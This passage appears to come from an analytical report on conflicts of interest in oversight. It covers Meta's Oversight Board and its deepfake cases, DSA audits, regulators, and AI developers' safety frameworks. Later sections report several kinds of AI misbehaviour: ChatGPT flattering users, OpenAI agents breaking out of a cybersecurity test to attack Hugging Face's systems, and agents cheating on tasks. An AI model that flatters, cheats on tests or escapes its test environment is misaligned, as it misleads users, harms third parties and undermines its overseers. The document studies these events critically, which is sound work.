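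Records of the launch decision could settle more of this than further tests of the generator. They could show who approved the editing feature, what warnings that person had read, and whether anyone estimated how much less people would use a stricter version. French investigators have searched X's offices, and Ofcom has sent the company legally binding requests for information, so authorities may already have some of these records.

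## Judging the reviewers: the Oversight Board, paid audits and regulators

Anyone who gets to read such records and rule on them is a reviewer, and reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. A panel that depends on a company's money may want to keep it, and a regulator may answer to ministers who want to avoid a trade dispute. Before relying on a reviewer's verdict, ask:

1. Who chooses the reviewer?
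2. Who pays, and can the payer stop?
3. What can the reviewer see?
4. What can it make the company do?
5. Does it publish enough for outsiders to check its work?

The table gives short answers for Meta's Oversight Board, for the auditors that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, and for regulators.

| Question | Oversight Board | DSA auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Its own members, after a first group that Meta helped pick | The platform | Governments |
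| Paid by | Meta, through a trust | The platform | Taxpayers or compulsory fees |
| Can see | What Meta supplies for a case, plus its own research | Internal data, premises and staff | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Can compel | A change to one post | A written reply | Documents, changes and fines |
| Publishes | Decisions with reasons | A report with confidential parts removed | Final decisions, often little before them |

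### Who chooses and pays the Oversight Board

Meta created the Board to make final decisions about difficult posts. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members jointly with them. Now, under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee proposes new members and the existing members vote on them, before the managers of a company owned by the Board's trust formally appoint them. Members' pay can't depend on how they rule, and the trustees can't remove a member over a content decision.

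Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. The Board said that Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later committed another $150 million, which Meta can't take back and the trust can spend only on the Board. Members therefore don't risk this year's pay by ruling against Meta.

The money in the Oversight Board's trust runs down over time, and Meta decides whether to top it up. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. They also said Meta was referring fewer cases. In May 2026, co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* a top-up that would keep the Board running through 2028. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*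 puts the top-up at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028*. At that rate, $13 million would last about five months.

Cuts can weaken a reviewer even if nobody intends them as punishment, because a smaller staff can prepare fewer cases. But there is little sign that the cuts have softened the Board's criticism of Meta. Four months after the top-up, the Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget.

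Meta also appoints the trustees. According to the Oversight Board's *HOW WE ARE GOVERNED*, the trust's chair, Stephen Neal, sits on the board of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to Meta. Trustees don't decide cases, so this interest has little bearing on rulings about deepfakes, but it has more on decisions about the Board's budget.

### What the Board can decide

Someone who posted or reported content can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board selects cases that could guide future decisions, so the share it decides against Meta can't be used to estimate how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong. The Board may be unable to review some serious content, because its charter excludes cases in which a ruling could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions.

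A five-member panel decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision. Meta has to carry out the ruling on the post under review unless doing so could break the law. For identical posts in a similar context, Meta only has to consider whether applying the ruling is technically and operationally feasible.

The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond within 60 days but can reject the recommendations. The Board has only the powers listed in its charter, which nobody can amend without Meta's agreement.

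### The Haifa video

On June 15, 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings surrounded by smoke. The overlaid text read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page presented itself as a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The news agency AFP had identified a very similar video from TikTok as fake. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several commenters said it was AI.

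More than 700,000 people or accounts may not have seen it, since one person can watch twice, but it had more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* traces how every check failed:

- Six users reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems didn't send it to a human reviewer.
- A classifier put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers the same day. They never reached it, which was common because Meta sends them more than they can review.
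- Meta's "AI Info" label appeared automatically only on still images that carried the right metadata. A video got one if the uploader admitted using AI, which someone running a fake news page was unlikely to do.
- Only Meta's in-house policy teams could add the stronger "High Risk AI" label, meant for content likely to deceive the public about something important. Nobody passed the video to them.

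One of the users who had reported the video appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts". Nothing in the appeal clearly showed that the user knew the video was fake, so an important case about AI labels reached the Board partly by luck.

The Board selected the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defended leaving the video up, arguing that it wasn't likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta told the Board that no outside partner had warned it about the video. Meta's policy teams now looked at the post for the first time and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

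The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and found that one administrator had misrepresented their identity, a second account belonged to someone whose other account Meta had already disabled, and a third had used deceptive methods to gain engagement. Meta disabled all three accounts, which removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, one of Meta's programmes for paying creators.

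On March 10, 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up without a High Risk AI label, though it agreed that the video didn't pose the kind of imminent danger that would justify removal. By then the post was gone, and almost nine months had passed since the war, which lasted less than two weeks. The Board had achieved more by questioning Meta than by issuing a binding ruling, and Meta could have asked itself the same questions in June. The Board had also found several copies of the video on Meta's services weeks after the original post, none of them labelled.

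### What Meta did with the recommendations

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on May 8. Board co-chair Mansour reviewed the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Write a separate rule for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous falsehoods in a crisis | Says its existing processes cover this |
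| Show Content Credentials widely; improve detection; mark everything Meta AI makes | Partly implementing all three |
| Use high-risk labels far more often; explain the penalties for hiding AI use | Assessing whether both are feasible |

Meta's refusal to create a separate rule may matter less than it appears to. The Board wanted one because Meta's instructions on AI labels are in its misinformation policy, although plenty of AI content isn't meant to deceive anyone. Meta could clarify the instructions without moving them. The feasibility assessment is more worrying, because the Board thought the Haifa video needed a high-risk label. Mansour writes that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

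Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). Mansour says that Meta has implemented 75% of them in full or in part. This is a respectable record for advice that a company can ignore, but the percentage counts a cheap clarification of the rules the same as an expensive new detection system. In the Haifa case, Meta could claim to have implemented four of the seven recommendations by counting its three partial measures and the one it says it already takes, even though it hasn't agreed to label any more videos like this one.

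The EU's AI Act now requires Meta to mark the output of its generators so that software can recognise it, which the Board had recommended but could not require.

### The Hungarian politician who was too early to label

The Board's next attempt to examine political deepfakes ended without a ruling. In November 2025, a Facebook page about Hungarian politics posted an eight-second video in which Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, seemed to rage about automated campaign calls. The caption linked the clip to a real interview he had walked out of in 2024. The video got more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of the reports for review, and an automated decision left the post up.

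Meta told the Board that the video wouldn't have merited a label because it appeared "well in advance" of the April 2026 election. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) adds that the clip seemed intended as comedy. More than 1,400 of the clip's roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing emojis. This supports Meta's reading, but people can also laugh at a politician because they believe a clip is real.

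The two cases show how short the period for applying a high-risk label could be. Meta thought it was too late to label the Haifa video by the time its policy staff saw it, and said the Magyar video had come too early.

The Board announced the case on April 23, 2026, after Magyar's party had won the election. It dropped the case on May 12 because the person who posted the video had deleted it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). The panel had already begun deliberating. A poster can therefore end a case by deleting the post, even when the case also raises questions about Meta's systems. The Board could avoid this by letting a panel finish its policy recommendations after the post is deleted, though that would probably require a rule change.

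The Board considered two more cases in September, both from the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reported that the Board told Meta to take down two deepfakes, one of a councillor in Scotland and one of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations. The councillor had reported the video of herself, which falsely showed her talking about refugees and rape, but no human at Meta reviewed her report or her appeal. When the Board raised the case, Meta again said the video needed no AI label.

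The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) also sets out where members disagreed. Most thought the video was hate speech against refugees, while a minority thought it was political speech aimed at the councillor's supposed views. Some members would have accepted the weaker AI Info label, and others would have removed the video as misinformation. Publishing these disagreements is one of the Board's strengths because it lets readers judge the reasoning for themselves.

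### Generators and revenue

The Board can ask Meta for information it reasonably needs to decide a case. Meta answered all its questions about the Haifa video, including those on detection and labelling. But the charter gives the Board no general right to inspect Meta's generators, test them before launch or read its revenue forecasts. The Board also could not have ordered Meta to raise the limit on how much revenue scam enforcement could cost.

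The Oversight Board has access to Meta's staff, but it relied on outside journalists for evidence about Meta's own generator. It cited one of Indicator's tests, which used ordinary accounts, to show that Meta was marking only part of what its AI tools produced.

The Board does comment on generators when they are relevant to a case. In June 2026, in a case about a sexualised deepfake, it said that Meta and other model developers should build safeguards into their systems. In the Haifa decision, it also took into account the money people can make from fake war footage. Mansour went further in his commentary, writing that such content is "sustained in part by" the "engagement-driven business model" of companies that supply both the creation tools and the platforms. This describes the dual-role problem directly, but it appeared in a blog post, which Meta doesn't have to answer.

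### How audits work under the Digital Services Act

Unlike the Board, which starts with one post, the DSA starts with a company's whole system and requires each very large platform to take four steps.

Article 34 requires the platform to assess the risks of its service at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. The platform must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If Grok's image editing was likely to have such an impact, X couldn't excuse a missing assessment by saying that the feature came out between annual reports.

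Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Under Article 37, an outside firm audits the platform at least once a year, at the platform's expense. Article 42 requires the platform to publish the risk assessment, its measures, the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the report. The platform may remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get the full ones.

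The auditor has much better access than the Board. The platform must let the auditor see relevant data and enter its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it can't reach an opinion, it has to explain why. Unless the result is positive without comments, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes an alternative.

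The platform also chooses the auditor, which is the weakest part of the design. Under the Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules stop a platform from paying directly for a good opinion, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. If an audit costs €2 million a year (an invented figure), a firm that could keep the client for ten years stands to lose up to €18 million in later fees if it isn't rehired after its first report. Experiments on how auditors are paid show whether such incentives change their findings, which matters for choosing a remedy.

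### Reading an audit report

The opinions on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce risks, are a better place to start than the overall result. These two duties cover most of the harm a generator might do, and many of the others, such as those on notices and contact points, are much easier to pass. If an auditor checked 50 duties and gave positive opinions on 48, the pass rate would be 96% even if the two failures were on Articles 34 and 35.

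It also matters whether the auditor tested the risk assessment or only confirmed that the company had written one. Vergnolle found that X's risk reports left out Grok, and reports with that gap could still describe a process, name the staff involved and carry the right signatures. An auditor who checks only the risks a company lists will miss any it left out. In a useful audit of a dual-role company, the auditor would start from a list of the company's generators and report where the assessment covers each one, what the company measured, and whether the auditor repeated any of the measurements.

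Auditors also need to check the numbers that the company supplies. TikTok reported more than four million labelled AI videos in its risk assessment. An auditor with internal access could draw a random sample of all videos and estimate how many synthetic ones had no label, which outside researchers can't do with search results.

If an auditor declined to give an opinion on a duty, that duty should count as unchecked. The auditor may have a good reason, such as missing data or an open investigation into the same conduct, but the company shouldn't get credit for a duty nobody could assess.

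Audits are also slow. A problem that begins at the start of a year-long audit period may not appear in a published report for 15 months, if the auditor finishes soon after the period ends and the platform takes the full three months to publish. Grok's worst nine days would be a small part of such a report, even if the auditor wrote about them at length.

### What regulators can do

Regulators have powers that the Oversight Board and paid auditors lack. Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand documents, interview people, inspect premises and order a platform to explain its algorithms. It can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover for breaking the Act's duties and up to 1% for supplying misleading information. Ofcom can also demand records and run its own tests, as it planned to do on X.

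The largest platforms help pay for this too, through a yearly Commission fee capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. On Meta's 2024 net income of about $62 billion, the cap comes to roughly $31 million, close to the $30 million a year that Meta promised the Oversight Board. But Meta can't cut the Commission's fee in response to a decision it dislikes.

The Commission is powerful but slow. It opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. The fine covered misleading blue checkmarks, poor records of advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to data, while the questions about illegal content took longer. Some delay protects the company, which has a right to see the evidence and reply. But AI Forensics published its first figures on Grok within days of the flood of images, and the Commission and Ofcom cases on the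 same images have run for most of a year without a final decision.

Even regulators with strong powers can be limited by the narrow scope of the laws they enforce. Ofcom can impose large fines, but not for most images made in Grok's separate app, because UK law does not cover them. Under the DSA, the Commission can examine whether a platform reduced the risks from synthetic content, but not whether the company should have built the generator.

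### Political pressure and the platforms' objections

Governments can also pressure another country's regulators and the people whose evidence those regulators use. In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four campaigners. It accused them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. One of the campaigners was Imran Ahmed, whose organisation published the estimate of three million sexualised Grok images the following month. The US Justice Department later refused to help the French investigation of X. Such pressure may not change the law, but it can slow a case or persuade a small research group to study something else.

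The worry about censorship has some basis. A government that polices deepfakes of politicians has an interest in which ones are removed, just as Meta has an interest in which advertisements stay up. This is a reason to have courts review regulators' orders to platforms, and to publish the reasons for each decision.

Platforms have objected to particular methods as well as to regulation in general. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission estimated their user numbers to calculate their supervisory fees. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The companies still had to pay for supervision, which shows that a court can correct a regulator's method without ending its work.

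In July 2025, X refused to give French investigators its recommendation algorithm, partly because it believed that the experts who would examine it were hostile to the company. It is fair to ask who chose a reviewer, but X's objection was a much better argument for appointing different experts, perhaps with a judge settling any dispute over the names, than for letting no expert see the algorithm.

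Regulators can also help outsiders judge the paid auditors. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta didn't properly assess or reduce the risk from scam advertisements over several years. Meta's auditors had to give opinions on the same duties for the same years. If the Commission confirms its findings, anyone can compare them with the published audits to see whether the auditors noticed the problem and whether their warnings became milder over the contract.

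## Applying the same tests to AI developers' safety rules

The companies that build the most capable AI models do most of the safety checking themselves, whereas paid auditors and regulators at least work outside the company they check. Each developer sets out in a safety framework which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer then runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model, and it earns far more if it does.

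AI developers' safety rules address much larger dangers than a fake endorsement. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But the conflict of interest resembles the one YouTube has when it rules on a clip made with Veo.

### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual process. The company identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold for each. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

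Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to learn what a user could get out of it by defeating its safeguards. If the scores look worrying, they can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel also reviews the planned safeguards and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's top management can reject the panel's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

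Every step needs judgment. Test scores are only a rough guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody can directly measure whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of something that has never happened, so a panel that badly wanted to release a model could often find a defensible reason for doing so.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares that document with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

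| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | "Appropriate governance function" |
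| Who may object | Staff, anonymously if they wish; trustees can demand outside review | Any employee, through a concerns policy | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |
| Outside testing | Compulsory if the trustees request it, and for some reports on the most capable models | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and trustees approve | Can justify weaker safeguards, if OpenAI says so publicly and stays stricter than the rival | Count as a reason to judge the added risk low |

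Anthropic's rules do the most to help objectors. At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve any outside reviewer.

Anthropic must commission an outside review if the trust asks for one. Without such a request, a review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In July 2026, the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably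 continue rather than accelerate. That may be right, but the company is defining a condition for when it must accept outside review without a request from the trust.

Google's document says least about who is responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the framework's new capability levels for less severe risks but called the governance section "thin". An employee who thought a release was unsafe couldn't tell from the framework whose decision to challenge.

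Google keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the work exploratory. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger of this kind in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and it cited its work on C2PA as one contribution. The risk most closely related to platform labels therefore fell outside the process that can stop an OpenAI release.

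All three companies let rivals' behaviour affect their own, which has a sensible justification. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, withholding a second one protects few people. Google says directly that in such a case "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

If every developer reasons this way, safeguards can weaken across the industry. Suppose one developer weakens its safeguards. A second cites the first and weakens its own a little less, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Each can truthfully say it added little to the danger, even though all three are less careful than before. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the rival slows this down. OpenAI also promises to announce the change, which would at least let outsiders see it happening, but Google makes no such promise.

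### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained the simplest commitment any of these companies had made. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors were doing, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

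Anthropic first loosened its policy in small ways. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a new model for the first time. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't require protection against insiders, which may be true, but the timing invites suspicion.

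The large change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and that promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

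Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones and loses its chance to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Revising the promise was more honest than keeping it and breaking it later. Anthropic also added duties, including a risk report every three to six months and an explanation of any decision that relies on rivals' conduct. But the old promise mattered most when stopping would mean falling behind, and the company now exempts that situation. A developer that cared only about revenue would have wanted the same exemption and could have given the same argument for it, so the revision doesn't reveal which motive was stronger. A later clarification says that Anthropic may still pause whenever it judges that it should.

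### What caution costs, and what OpenAI did with Astra

In the earlier formula, G was the revenue a generator loses under a strict rule. For a company whose main product is its models, G can be nearly all of its revenue. Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If running those models cost $1 billion, monitoring them would add about $200 million.

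Limits on computing power can restrict a safety team's work, much as Meta restricted its scam enforcers by limiting how much revenue they could cost the company. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The published promise stayed the same, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

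OpenAI's launch of Astra is useful to examine because the company published its decisions as it made them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, discussed below. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

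These delays are evidence that AI developers don't always put revenue first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first, and warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But the break-in had just made another accident much more damaging for the company, and announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its programming ability to customers.

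Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. For a model at the Critical threshold, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development, as the framework required. A slowdown falls short of a halt, and some training of Astra continued in August under the new controls. On August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions.

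OpenAI could reasonably answer that "cannot rule out" isn't a finding, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it made one. But the framework also said that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewrite was still under way. In a single announcement on September 1, OpenAI described the protections a Critical model needs and declared that Astra had them, so nobody outside the company had a chance to question the standard before OpenAI applied it.

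Some of the evidence in that announcement is encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but a refusal rate alone is weak evidence of how well the whole system would resist a persistent attacker.

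### Kept promises and disputed ones

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. One of these was to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%, while the average was just over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

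The researchers could score only what companies disclosed. A company might guard its models well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of conduct. The same is true of the earlier study of forty platforms' written rules.

A more specific dispute arose in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model acting harmfully on its own, which OpenAI's framework requires at that level. It argued this also broke California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously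 for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

Both sides can cite the framework. Its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring description of the risk does. OpenAI's reading is possible, but only if the description limits the list. The company that writes an unclear rule gets to interpret it first, usually when it has a product ready to release.

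*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique from 2025, found that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also described the new version as better structured than the old one and more serious about risks from internal use.

Another disagreement is about who does the checking. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the break-in and ahead of a planned stock-market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for each risk all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. The reporting structure alone doesn't show whether this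 puts better experts in charge of each subject or leaves nobody with the standing to object to a release as a whole.

Developers have also begun to keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its new Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with Californian and European law, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements elsewhere and calls its policy voluntary. Anyone checking a promise needs to know which document contains it, because a company may be able to drop a voluntary promise without breaking any law.

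### When ChatGPT became too flattering

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. It endorsed bad plans and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank. The company had begun to reward the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Before the launch, the model did well on the standard tests and in a small user trial, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

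Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of The New York Times reported on the commercial side in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Employees told them that people who got the new version in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the model's manner had warned that this version was too eager to please. The reporters also found that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made the chatbot safer, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

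Daily return visits are a reasonable measure of a product's usefulness unless the harm itself brings people back, as xAI's focus on how long people spent with Grok also showed. OpenAI did better than X in one respect, since it withdrew the faulty version within days and explained what had gone wrong. It also promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. Outsiders could check that promise only if OpenAI disclosed which launches it had blocked.

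The safety framework played no part in this. Flattery may harm many people a little and a few people badly, but that doesn't look like thousands of deaths from a single cause. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework ten days before the update.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then allowed outside researchers to investigate what the agents had done.

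METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, they examined the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could remove information before publication, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they marked.

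That statement makes the report much more useful, because readers know that the missing parts didn't change the result. Six days on site also gave the investigators far better access than Indicator had to YouTube or AI Forensics had to X. But on the five questions for reviewers, the investigation was more like an invited visit than an inspection. OpenAI decided whether it would happen and on what terms, and the investigators could neither demand documents nor order changes. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

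METR wants a further, independent investigation into the root cause of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether the agents had learned to misbehave in particular training runs and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

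California may get some of those answers in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The suit accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community in general. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it strictly controlled those experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

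No court has ruled on these allegations, but two of OpenAI's own statements are relevant to them. In August, the company said its earlier monitoring had focused on what it considered its riskiest work and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. In September, it said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI meant this as reassurance about its products, but it also suggests that the company had effective protection available and didn't use it in the experiment.

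The break-in exposed a weakness in how frameworks divide safeguards between development and release. OpenAI's rules are strictest about release, and require full safeguards during development only for a Critical model. But the harm happened during testing, when the company was supposed to discover danger. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

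The lawsuit also gives developers mixed incentives. If courts punish misleading assurances about safety, companies will have more reason to keep their assurances, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

### An outside scoreboard

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks, for instance by getting around a test instead of solving it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. Google applies the same framework to both models, so sharing a framework evidently doesn't ensure similar behaviour.

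This is the closest thing developers have to Indicator's label audits, because it measures what models do rather than what companies promise. But the averages can hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. The first model would be much more dangerous to anyone whose work resembled the scenario where it cheated.

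Gray Swan sells safety testing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sponsored its public contests for finding flaws in models. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI's model, Astra, later came out best in the comparison. This doesn't show that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, and Astra may simply cheat less, but a group with no ties to any of the developers should repeat the tests. Anyone with ordinary paid access to the models could do so.

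### The dispute over law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for compulsory rules but opposes a general pause. Under his proposal, the leading developers would undergo risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

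A law of this kind would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, since competitors would have to pause too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

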